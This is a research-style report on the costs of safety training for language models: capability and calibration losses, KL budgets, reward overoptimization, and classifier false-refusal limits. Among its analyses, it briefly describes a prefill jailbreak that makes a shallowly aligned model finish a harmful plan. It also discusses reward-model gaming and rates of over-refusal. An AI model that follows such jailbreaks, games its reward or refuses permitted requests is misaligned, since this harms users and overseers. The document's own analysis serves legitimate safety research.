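Sun, Zhang and colleagues' method removes the part of each safety gradient that conflicts with gradients from a few hundred general examples. On Llama, it kept 94% of the StrongReject gain and cut the IFEval loss from 10.2 to 7.0 points. On Qwen2.5, it kept 93% of the gain and cut the loss from 7.0 to 1.3 points. Training took 61% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, but less time than mixing in 10,000 general examples. The main results have no error bars. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a difference of less than about 6 points between two models could be due to chance unless they are compared prompt by prompt.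 The evidence that the method reduced the IFEval loss is therefore suggestive on Qwen2.5 and weak on Llama.

### Safety text in pretraining

Tice and colleagues intervened during pretraining instead, by adding text about well-behaved AI. Their models lost up to 4 points on average over seven tests, scoring 0.49 without the added text and 0.45 with it throughout pretraining. Most of that fall came from two tests. Accuracy dropped from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The IFEval score did not fall.

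Adding the text only near the end of pretraining changed which skills declined. ARC Easy stayed at 83%, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%, and the average score was 0.47. After preference training, these models chose the misaligned option slightly more often than models trained on the text from the start (15.2% compared with 13.2%), so most of the benefit remained.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for the researchers to repeat runs with different seeds. They also note that the models that had the text throughout were trained on the data in a different order, which might itself have changed the scores. It therefore seems possible that the true average loss is zero, or that it is larger than 4 points.

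### Calibration

A model can keep its accuracy and become worse at judging when it is right. It is well calibrated if, of all the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability, about 70% are correct. The usual measure sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, n is the total, and ECE stands for expected calibration error. On part of MMLU, OpenAI reported an ECE of 0.007 for pretrained GPT-4 and 0.074 after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from less than 1 percentage point to more than 7, although the model's exam scores did not change.

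In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that newer models still became overconfident and gave less varied answers after alignment. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after alignment recovered much of the lost calibration, and some of the averaged models were more accurate than either original.

Neither comparison isolates safety training, because both cover post-training as a whole. If labelers prefer confident answers, preference training for helpfulness could explain the loss of calibration just as well. A developer could test this by comparing the calibration error of a helpful-only model and its safety-trained counterpart on the same questions, which would add almost nothing to the cost of an ordinary benchmark run.

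### Variety

Accuracy tests usually take one answer per question, so they can't detect when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. To measure variety, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and calculate how much they differ in wording or meaning. Low variety is harmless when a model refuses the bank robbery request, but it makes the model less useful to someone who asks for ten ideas for a board game about bank robbers.

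*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but handled unfamiliar prompts better. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues followed a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through its training stages. When they asked for poems in the ordinary way, the model after DPO retained about 24% of the pretrained model's variety. When they asked for several poems at once, each with a probability, it retained about 67%, so changing the prompt recovered much of the lost variety.

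Only 15% of the prompts in Tülu 3's DPO pool concerned safety, so the fall to 24% is an effect of preference training in general, and the share due to the safety prompts is unknown.

### Why the results disagree

One reason is the baseline, as an overlooked comparison in Niu and colleagues' data shows. They trained one copy of Llama 3 with DPO on safety labels and another on helpfulness rankings from the same dataset. The model averaged 43.6 over the seven general tests before training, 38.9 after safety training and 38.2 after helpfulness training. Its GSM8K scores were 75.4, 62.6 and 60.0, respectively.

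Safety training lowered the average score by 4.7 points relative to the original model, but the safety-trained model scored 0.7 points higher than the helpfulness-trained copy. Most of the loss seems to come from applying DPO with this dataset, whether for safety or helpfulness, perhaps because other models wrote the answers in it. The copy resembles a helpful-only model in one important way, since its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. But it started from a model that Meta had already trained for safety, and the average combines very different tests, so the 0.7-point difference is not a precise estimate of safety training's effect.

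The capability loss also depends on the starting model. The same safety DPO lowered Llama's score by 4.7 points and Qwen2.5's by only 0.4. But it also cut Llama's harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 34% to 15%, while Qwen2.5's barely changed. A small capability loss may just mean that the training had little effect on that model.

Model size explains less of the capability loss from safety training than the 2022 results suggested. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on safety data and measured how many points each lost on IFEval.

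| Parameters | IFEval before | Loss after fine-tuning | Loss after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion | 54.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 billion | 64.3 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

With DPO, the loss shrinks as models grow, which fits the pattern Bai and colleagues found. With fine-tuning, the largest model lost the most points, but the smallest lost the largest share of its score. The SAVeR² results show no steady trend with size, and the 671-billion-parameter model lost more than a point on MMLU. These studies give no good reason to assume that the loss disappears in very large models.

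Researchers also disagree about which skills suffer. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning degrades more than other abilities, but they tested only reasoning. Safety fine-tuning hurt instruction following much more than general knowledge in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' models, whereas instruction following was the best-preserved skill in the pretraining experiments. A developer therefore can't assume that a benchmark that detects losses from one method will also detect losses from another.

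The most extreme result, a 31-point loss in a 32-billion-parameter model, is probably due to the training data, which contained a thousand copies of one refusing thought. It should not be treated as the normal effect of safety training. The near-zero results need the same caution because they come from researchers testing their own methods, who sometimes gave the model extra training in the tested skills and usually used too few questions to rule out a loss of one or two points. A reasonable reading of the recent studies is that careful additional safety training of an open model lowers scores on general tests by 0 to 5 points, with larger losses on single skills.

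That range may not apply to the largest commercial models. Their developers train for safety alongside many other skills, use far more data and have the resources to repair whatever the first attempt breaks. They also have helpful-only models to compare against. OpenAI built a helpful-only GPT-4o for research, and Anthropic has used helpful-only versions of its models to test for dangerous abilities. But developers rarely publish general test scores for both the helpful-only version and the released model, so outsiders usually cannot work out how much capability a 2026 frontier model lost when its developer trained it to refuse.

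## The trade-off curve between safety and capability

A two-point capability loss is well worth accepting if the model stops helping with robberies, but not if it helps as readily as before. Nearly every method has a setting that trades safety against capability, such as the penalty β, the number of training steps or the share of safety prompts. Training at several settings traces out a curve. Most published results, including most of those above, pair one safety score with one capability score, which gives only a single point on that curve.

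### Two curves that cross

Suppose a developer trains four models with each of two methods and compares all eight with the same helpful-only model. The table gives the capability loss, in points, at each level of safety. (The numbers are invented.)

| Harmful requests refused | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 7.0 | 4.0 |

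At equal safety, A is better than B below 95% and worse above it. If someone published only A's 90% model and B's 99% model, A would seem to lose 2.5 fewer points than B, although at 99% it loses 3 more.

When the methods are compared at equal capability, the better one again depends on the level chosen. At a capability loss of 2.5 points, developers get about 93% refusals from A and 90% from B. At a loss of 4 points, A reaches 96% and B 99%. A developer with a fixed safety requirement should compare capability losses at that level, and one with a fixed limit on capability loss should compare safety at that limit. Researchers who don't know their readers' requirements should publish the whole curves. For a developer who can use either method, the Pareto frontier (the outcomes where safety cannot rise without capability falling) follows A up to 95% refusals and B above that.

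Real models rarely have exactly the same safety score, so the developer has to interpolate to compare their capability, and errors in the safety score carry over into that comparison. Between 95% and 99% safety, method A loses one point of capability for each point of safety it gains. A refusal rate of 97% measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about half a point, which adds about half a point of uncertainty to the estimated capability loss.

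Training can also aim at a chosen safety level, as Safe RLHF does by limiting average cost. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve the same problem with DPO. They consider a stricter version, in which every answer must stay within the limit, but set it aside as too hard for neural networks. The average is easier to control but permits bad answers. If a harmless answer has a cost of −1 and a robbery plan a cost of 9, a model that gives the plan one time in ten has an average cost of zero. Two models with the same average cost can therefore differ greatly in their worst answers.

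Drawing a whole curve takes many training runs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models to compare supervised fine-tuning with GRPO. They taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model mathematics, chemistry or tool use and measured how well it kept its older skills. With GRPO, the older scores stayed almost level as the new skill improved. With fine-tuning on chemistry and tool use, the model kept some of its older skills while its accuracy on the new task was modest, then lost them quickly as that accuracy rose. A comparison at one modest level of accuracy would have missed much of the difference. None of these tasks concerned safety, but the same design would work for safety training.

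### KL divergence as the amount of change spent

Researchers often draw a related curve, with reward on one axis and KL divergence on the other. KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, so it can serve as a budget. The model in the earlier example refuses the bank robbery request 20% of the time and otherwise gives one particular plan. Raising refusals to 40% requires a KL of 0.10, 83% requires 0.92, and 100% requires 1.61. (These figures and all those below use natural logarithms.) The last 17 percentage points require between six and seven times as much KL as the first 20.

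For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above follows from ranking all possible answers by their reward. If a share u of them score lower than a given answer, choosing the best of n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The formula is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers. It gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

The derivation assumes that the model almost never produces the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. The gap between the formula and the actual KL matters for safety because models often repeat a stock refusal. The table compares the two for the model above, assuming that the reward model always scores the refusal highest.

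| n | KL by the formula | Actual KL | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.44 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.61 | 100% |

Once the model always refuses, a larger n changes nothing, but the formula's value keeps rising. A developer who relied on that value would think the model had moved much further than it had.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, according to the reward model. This limit is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Raising it by those 14 points requires generating four times as many answers and, by the formula, almost triples the KL.

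### When more reward makes the answers worse

Those win rates are based on the reward model's scores, which only estimate what people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a developer optimizes harder against such an estimate. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those smaller models, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

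The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. If the formulas hold that far past the peak, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about seven times for reinforcement learning.

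The faulty reward model from the first section, which rewards refusals whenever the word "robber" appears, would produce this pattern. True quality would rise while the policy learned to refuse the robbery plan, then fall once the policy could gain more reward only by refusing the board game request too.

DPO drops the separate reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods.

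More preference data moves the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality among answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 units.

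In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. Log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. The researchers used best-of-n and reweighted samples without training a policy, and they did not test harmlessness separately from other preferences.

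A KL penalty gives only limited protection against over-optimizing a reward model. In the reinforcement-learning runs of Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model, because it needs to give the wildly overrated answers only slightly more often, which adds little KL. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this failure is more a risk for future rewards than a problem with current ones.

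### What equal KL leaves open

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimized a model. They found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar changes in reward. They also point out that a model can change in ways that increase its KL divergence without raising its reward.

Equal KL also doesn't mean equal safety, because an average over prompts hides where the model changed. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful and two models both have an average KL of about 0.1. One might have a KL of 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the rest, which is enough to make refusals common. The other might have a KL of 0.11 on harmless prompts and 0 on harmful ones, so it would be no safer and might be worse at ordinary work. *SAVeR²*, the reinforcement-learning method with four safety rewards, measured KL separately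 on safety and general prompts. It was high throughout the answer on safety prompts and very low on general ones.

How well safety training resists attack also depends on where in an answer it changes the model's output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens. A model trained this way might reliably begin "I can't help," yet finish the robbery plan if an attacker makes its answer start with "First, you will need." *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that spreads the change evenly over the answer. A model trained the usual way could have the same total KL as one using this method and be much easier to attack.

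Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts capability loss. They measured KL on the newly taught task alone and compared it with the decline in older skills. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier, the figure cited in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but 71% in language models.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship in models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across three tasks and three training methods, the correlation between KL and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation. Pooling tasks with very different KL values may have weakened the correlation. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but between the two versions of fine-tuning, a larger KL did not always come with a larger drop. For example, when the smaller model trained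 on MMLU questions, imitating outside answers gave a larger KL than imitating its own correct answers (48 against 39) but a smaller drop (29% against 35%).

These forgetting studies also measure KL in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's answers instead of the trained model's. If the original model answered the robbery request with a plan 80% of the time and the trained model always refuses, the penalty's KL is 1.61, but the studies' KL is infinite because the trained model assigns zero probability to the plan. A report should therefore state the direction of the KL as well as the prompts used to measure it.

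### Safety and capability as directions

Young proposed a geometric model in 2026 that tries to derive the curve from the inside of a language model. While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a list of d numbers, which one can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. Safety is a direction v in that space, and moving along it makes the model safer. A capability is another direction, c, in which a test score rises fastest. Training moves the point by some amount δ, and the two gains are the parts of that movement along each direction:

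ΔS = ⟨v, δ⟩  and  ΔC = ⟨c, δ⟩

The KL penalty limits how far training can move the model, so Young requires the length of δ to be at most B. For small movements, KL grows with the square of the distance, so doubling B takes four times the KL.

The overlap between safety and capability is

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where P_C v is the part of v that lies within the space spanned by all the capability directions. With only one capability, τ is the squared cosine of the angle α between v and c. A developer who insists on leaving capability unchanged must drop that part of the movement, and the largest safety gain still available is

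B · √(1 − τ)

If τ = 0.01, protecting capability reduces the possible safety gain by 0.5%, to 0.995B. If τ = 0.36, it reduces the gain by 20%, to 0.8B.

Even when τ is small, safety training can noticeably reduce capability if the developer does not protect it. At τ = 0.01 the cosine has magnitude 0.1, so moving the full distance B toward safety changes capability by 0.1B, a tenth of the safety gain. If that change is a loss, the developer can avoid it by giving up only 0.5% of the safety gain. In this model, the last bit of safety requires a disproportionately large loss of capability, so a developer should usually be willing to give it up.

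### A square has no sign

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which determines whether safety training helps or harms capability. The table follows from Young's equations for one capability. The largest possible safety gain is B in every row.

| Cosine of the angle | τ | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995B | −0.1B |
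| +0.1 | 0.01 | 0.995B | +0.1B |
| −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8B | −0.6B |
| +0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8B | +0.6B |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −B |
| +1 | 1 | 0 | +B |

τ is 0.36 for a cosine of either −0.6 or +0.6, but −0.6 means a serious conflict between safety and capability, while +0.6 means that safety training makes the model considerably more capable. At +0.6, holding capability fixed would be a mistake because it would give up some safety and all of the capability gain.

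The difficulty is clearest when the angle is zero. Young describes this as the hardest case, in which safety costs capability nearly one for one. But the frontier equation is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

At α = 0, ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict one-for-one at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. Reversing the direction of c would fix the description, but it would contradict the definition of c as the direction in which the capability score rises, and it would leave τ unchanged. Young allows elsewhere for a "negative tax," in which a capability gain adds to safety. The equations can therefore describe both conflict and shared gains, but τ cannot distinguish between them.

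This affects the paper's main practical proposal, which is to compute τ for each skill before safety training and use it to predict which skills will decline most. Suppose three skills have cosines of +0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. Their τ values are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the proposal predicts the largest loss for the first skill, which actually improves. It also predicts nine times as much loss for the second skill as for the third, while the model's equation for ΔC gives three times as much. Using the cosine itself would fix both problems without extra computation.

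Young also confuses a loss with an overlap when interpreting null-space projection. The method lost less than 1% of capability on most tests, which Young takes to mean that τ, the overlap, is small in current models. But projection removes movement along capability directions by design, so in the geometric model the loss would be zero for any τ. A large τ would instead reduce the safety gain. Estimating τ would require comparing the safety gains with and without projection at the same B.

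### Straight lines and untested predictions

The model assumes that safety and capability behave like straight directions, at least near the starting point. Earlier work gives this some support, having found that a single direction accounts for much of a language model's refusal behavior. But distinguishing the bank robbery from the board game may take more than one direction, and Young acknowledges that the directions may also change over large movements.

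If earlier training has already brought a skill close to its peak, there may be no clear direction in which it improves. In that case, a small change to the model hardly affects the skill and a larger one reduces it, so the loss of skill depends more on how far safety training moves the model than on the direction.

The model also describes training by a single average movement, which leaves out one of the main ways to avoid a capability loss. Good safety training should move the language model a lot on the robbery prompt and hardly at all on the game, and the KL measurements from *SAVeR²* suggest that it can.

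Young's paper contains no experiments, and it presents its explanations of earlier results as illustrations, not evidence. Its predictions remain open, including one about the model's width, d. If a skill is unrelated to safety, its direction overlaps with the safety direction only because many features have to share limited space, and the expected overlap is 1/d. With 100 such skills and a width of 4,096, τ would be about 0.024, and doubling the width would halve it. Skills that share something with safety would keep their overlap at any size. Young expects the overlap to shrink for arithmetic and translation but persist for chemistry and persuasive writing. The uneven losses across model sizes in the previous section don't settle this, because nobody measured the angles between the directions.

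Another prediction is that holding a capability fixed can reduce a conflict between two safety goals. If reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from reasoning, and holding reasoning fixed would remove that part. Testing any of these predictions would require measuring the directions and then recording the forecast before training the model.

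### How loss-reducing methods change the curve

A lower learning rate, fewer training steps or a stronger KL penalty reduces how much safety training changes the model. The model usually moves back along the same trade-off curve, losing less capability but gaining less safety. To shift the curve itself, a method has to change the direction of training so that the model keeps more capability at the same level of safety.

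Mixing pretraining text into training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, adds a second goal to the objective. When safety updates make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, the gradient from that text counteracts them. This can shift the trade-off curve if it mostly reverses changes that weren't needed for safety. If it also reverses the refusals, the model just moves back along the same curve. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used a similar method, mixing in general instruction data. When they fine-tuned Llama, this method scored lower than simple model averaging on both StrongReject and IFEval, so averaging was better on those two tests regardless of how safety is weighed against capability. In their fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5, the added data made training take 2.2 times as long.

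Model averaging needs no further training, only arithmetic on the parameters and an evaluation of each mixture. If safety and capability change linearly with the mixing weight, averaging the old and new models equally keeps half the safety gain and half the capability loss. A developer could get the same result by sending each request at random to one of the two models, so averaging shifts the trade-off curve only if it does better than random routing. For the fine-tuned Llama model, averaging kept 51% of the StrongReject gain with 33% of the IFEval loss. This is about two points better on IFEval than random routing, too small a difference to be sure of. Giving each layer its own weight might do better, but would require evaluating many more mixtures.

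Low-rank updates restrict the directions in which training can move the weights. For a parameter matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Young estimates that a randomly oriented capability would overlap with such an update by only 8/4,096, or 0.2%. But the directions of training aren't random, and they may be the ones that safety shares with other skills. A low rank also doesn't limit how far the weights move. Both points would help explain why LoRA sometimes preserved capability and sometimes ruined it in the studies above. LoRA saves compute because the developer can skip the gradients for the frozen parameters. That reduces a training step from about 6N to 4N FLOP per token, and memory use falls much further.

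Gradient projection changes the direction most explicitly. The developer calculates gradients on a few general examples and turns them into a set of perpendicular directions, U. The method of Sun, Zhang and colleagues then replaces each safety gradient g with

g − U(Uᵀg)

Suppose g is (0.6, 0.8) and the general examples give the direction (1, 0). The update becomes (0, 0.8). The squared overlap was 0.36, and the update keeps 80% of its original length, as in the geometric model. Like τ, this formula ignores the sign of the overlap, so it removes the 0.6 whether that part of the update would have harmed general skills or improved them. With a single reference direction, the developer could check the sign first and keep the overlap when it helps.

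Projection protects only the skills that the reference examples cover. The protection is also temporary, because the directions change as the model trains. In the DPO experiments on Qwen2.5, the score on SimpleQA was 1.57% without projection and 1.50% with fixed directions. Recalculating the directions every five steps raised it to 3.35%. The fine-tuning version took 61% longer to train than ordinary fine-tuning but processed only 11% more tokens, so the extra arithmetic accounts for little of the increase. Storing and moving the reference gradients probably takes some of the remaining time. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so two of them for a 7-billion-parameter model take up 28 GB at 16-bit precision.

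## Combining the costs and writing a budget

Making a model safer can lower its score on a mathematics test, add seconds of waiting, use GPU-hours and lead the model to wrongly refuse requests involving board games. These effects are measured in different units, so they can't be added directly. Converting them into one unit gives a total that a developer can compare with the price of other work, but every conversion rests on assumptions that can fail, so a budget also needs a separate limit for each kind of cost.

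### Turning lost points into extra compute

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposes measuring a capability loss by the extra inference compute that the safety-trained model needs to match the baseline's score. If it needs T% more compute, the tax is T%.

Suppose a helpful-only model solves 60% of a set of tasks and its safety-trained counterpart solves 55%. The developer can have the safety-trained model attempt some tasks twice and use a selector to keep the better answer. If the attempts are independent and the selector always identifies a correct answer, the chance that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds is 0.45 × 0.55, or 24.75%. Regaining the five points therefore takes second attempts on 5/24.75 of the tasks, a tax of about 20%.

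This assumes the developer chooses those tasks at random. If the selector can check the first answer before the second attempt starts, as a test suite can for code, the model retries only the tasks it failed. Each retry succeeds 55% of the time, so retrying 9% of all tasks is enough.

### When second attempts recover less

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder for the model than others. If p is the model's chance of solving a given task and p̄ is the average over all tasks, a second attempt with a perfect selector adds on average

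p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p between tasks. If the model always solves 55% of the tasks and never solves the others, this is zero, and no number of attempts will regain the lost points. In a milder case, the model always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves 30%, and solves the remaining 30% half the time. Its score is still 55%, but a second attempt adds only 7.5 points instead of 24.75.

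Selectors also make mistakes. If exactly one of two answers is right and the selector picks it with probability q, the gain from a second attempt is 2q − 1 times the gain with a perfect selector. The table shows how many tasks need a second attempt to bring the score from 55% back to 60%.

| Attempts | Chance that the selector picks the right answer | Points gained if every task gets a second attempt | Tasks that need a second attempt |
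|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100% | 24.75 | 20% |
| Independent | 75% | 12.4 | 40% |
| Independent | 60% | 4.95 | All, and the score only reaches 59.95% |
| Mixed difficulty | 100% | 7.5 | 67% |
| Mixed difficulty | 75% | 3.75 | Two attempts are not enough |

The selector also uses compute. If it is a language model as large as the main one and reads both answers, the 20% in the first row becomes about 60% in FLOP.

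The measured gain from retries can be far below the ideal. *EcoAlign* (2025), a paper on models that process both images and text, reports that choosing the best of five answers cost 5.6 times as much as ordinary inference and took 5.2 times as long, while the average utility score rose only from 70.4 to 73.9. If that score were a plain success rate, five independent attempts with a perfect selector would have brought it above 99. The score is actually an average over several benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but a developer should measure the gain from retries instead of assuming it.

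Retries also don't help when the model has lost the ability or always refuses. Suppose the safety-trained model lost its five points because it refuses every question that mentions robbers. Retrying those questions would produce more refusals. The developer could still bring the average back to 60% by retrying other tasks and report a modest tax, but someone asking for the rules of the board game would still get no answer. The conversion can restore the average score without restoring performance on the tasks the model lost.

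A developer should therefore find out what kind of loss training has caused before converting it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) suggests checking how well the model still predicts held-out pretraining text. Roitman expects the error to jump if training has overwritten an ability and to stay level if training has only suppressed it. This check needs no task-specific data, but an average over ordinary text could easily miss the loss of one narrow skill. Sampling many answers to the failed questions is a more direct test of whether retries can help.

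### Why best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks costs 30%

In Leike's conversion, a model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100%, because it generates two answers instead of one. If a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, he multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%.

These examples follow different rules. The 100% leaves out the first answer, which the model would have generated anyway. Best-of-4 needs three extra answers, so by the same rule it costs 3 × 10%, or 30%. In general, best-of-n on a share s of tasks adds

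s · (n − 1)

The 40% figure would be right if the developer generated one answer, discarded it as inadequate and then generated four new ones, making five answers on a tenth of the tasks. But there is usually no reason to discard the first answer, because the selector can consider it along with three new ones. The difference is small here, but counting a discarded first answer for best-of-2 on every task would give a tax of 200% rather than 100%.

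### Spreading one-time costs over use

To compare the one-time cost of training with the running cost of a filter, the developer divides the training cost by the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime.

Suppose a safer training run takes 10²² FLOP more than the alternative, which is to add a filter that increases inference compute by 1%. The model has 100 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and the filter adds 2 × 10⁹. The two options use equal compute after

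10²² / (2 × 10⁹) = 5 × 10¹² tokens

or 5 trillion. Below that, the filter uses less compute, and above it, training does. At the average length of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled in 2025, about 20,000 tokens including the input, 5 trillion tokens is 250 million exchanges. A service with 10 million such exchanges a day would get there in 25 days.

The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the filter. With an overhead of 23.7%, like that of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, it falls to about 210 billion tokens. It also depends on utilization. If each training operation costs twice as much as each filter operation, the break-even point in dollars is 10 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

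This comparison is only useful if both options make the system about equally safe, and they may not. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts that people had written to break Anthropic's safeguards. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, because the attackers had often changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters. Harmlessness training reduced this rate only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. These were deliberate attacks on a filtered system, so the results are weak evidence about plain harmful requests. Against attacks like these, however, using 10²² FLOP for more harmlessness training might not replace the filter at any volume of use.

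A budget in dollars can include costs that a budget in FLOP leaves out, such as labels and red-teaming. If these cost $1 million for a model, they add 20 cents per million tokens when spread over 5 trillion tokens, and $2 when spread over 500 billion. A small developer can therefore pay ten times as much per token for the same work. The cost per token also depends on a forecast of how many tokens the model will serve, and a developer that replaces the model after a few months may not reach that number.

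As with guided decoding, a filter's running cost can soon exceed the compute cost of training. Roitman estimates that 10,000 steps of RLHF on a 70-billion-parameter model would take 64 A100 chips 125 hours, or $9,600 at $1.20 per GPU-hour. At list prices, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would cost as much after processing about 600,000 average exchanges. The training figure is a rough estimate for the whole of RLHF, and the classifier figure relies on list prices, but even if the true number of exchanges were ten times higher, a large service would reach it quickly.

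Running costs multiply, because a filter has to read every attempt and shorter answers make every attempt cheaper. If safety training shortens answers by 10%, the model needs second attempts on 20% of tasks, and a filter adds 1%, the total is

0.90 × 1.20 × 1.01 = 1.09

or 9% more than the baseline. Spreading an additional 10²² FLOP of training over 5 trillion tokens adds another percentage point.

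### Limits that developers and researchers have used

Few published limits on the cost of safety have numbers attached, and the clearest ones apply to filters. When Sharma and colleagues tuned Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, they tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three caps on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than without the filters on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
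- at most 5% in total on single-turn requests from WildChat
- at most 5 points more than without the filters on OR-Bench

The cap on single-turn requests is a total, so it includes refusals by the model itself. The other caps limit only the increase. The researchers wanted to avoid frustrating legitimate users, but they do not explain why they chose 0.5 and 5 instead of, say, 1 and 10.

An earlier prototype that put robustness first would have refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The tuned system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The caps explain only part of the difference, since the researchers also added many more categories of permitted content and improved the training data. One refusal rate also doesn't suit every policy. The 0.38-point increase comes from rules about chemical weapons. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological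 and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for each of their newer classifiers so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat. This limit also made the designs easier to compare, because designs with the same refusal rate differ only in compute and in how many attacks they stop.

The closest thing to a published limit on capability loss is Roitman's advice to stop reinforcement learning when the alignment tax exceeds an acceptable threshold, "typically 2–5% MMLU regression". He gives no reason or source for the range and does not say whether he means percentage points or a share of the original score. For a model that scores 60% on MMLU, a 5% loss could mean 5 points or 3. The choice of test matters even more. If he means points, the safety-tuned Qwen2.5 model that lost 7 points on IFEval would be within the limit,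 because its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points.

*Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting open models from attackers who try to remove their safety training, allowed the share of harmless requests that a model refused to rise by at most 10 points. For a model with 122 billion parameters, the version from the fourth round of training exceeded this limit, at 11.8 points, so the researchers went back to the third-round version, at 8.5. The 95% interval for the third-round version runs from 5.9 to 11.1 points, and the paper acknowledges that only the point estimate passes. This version would have failed the non-inferiority rule described earlier, which puts the largest plausible rise at about 10.7 points.

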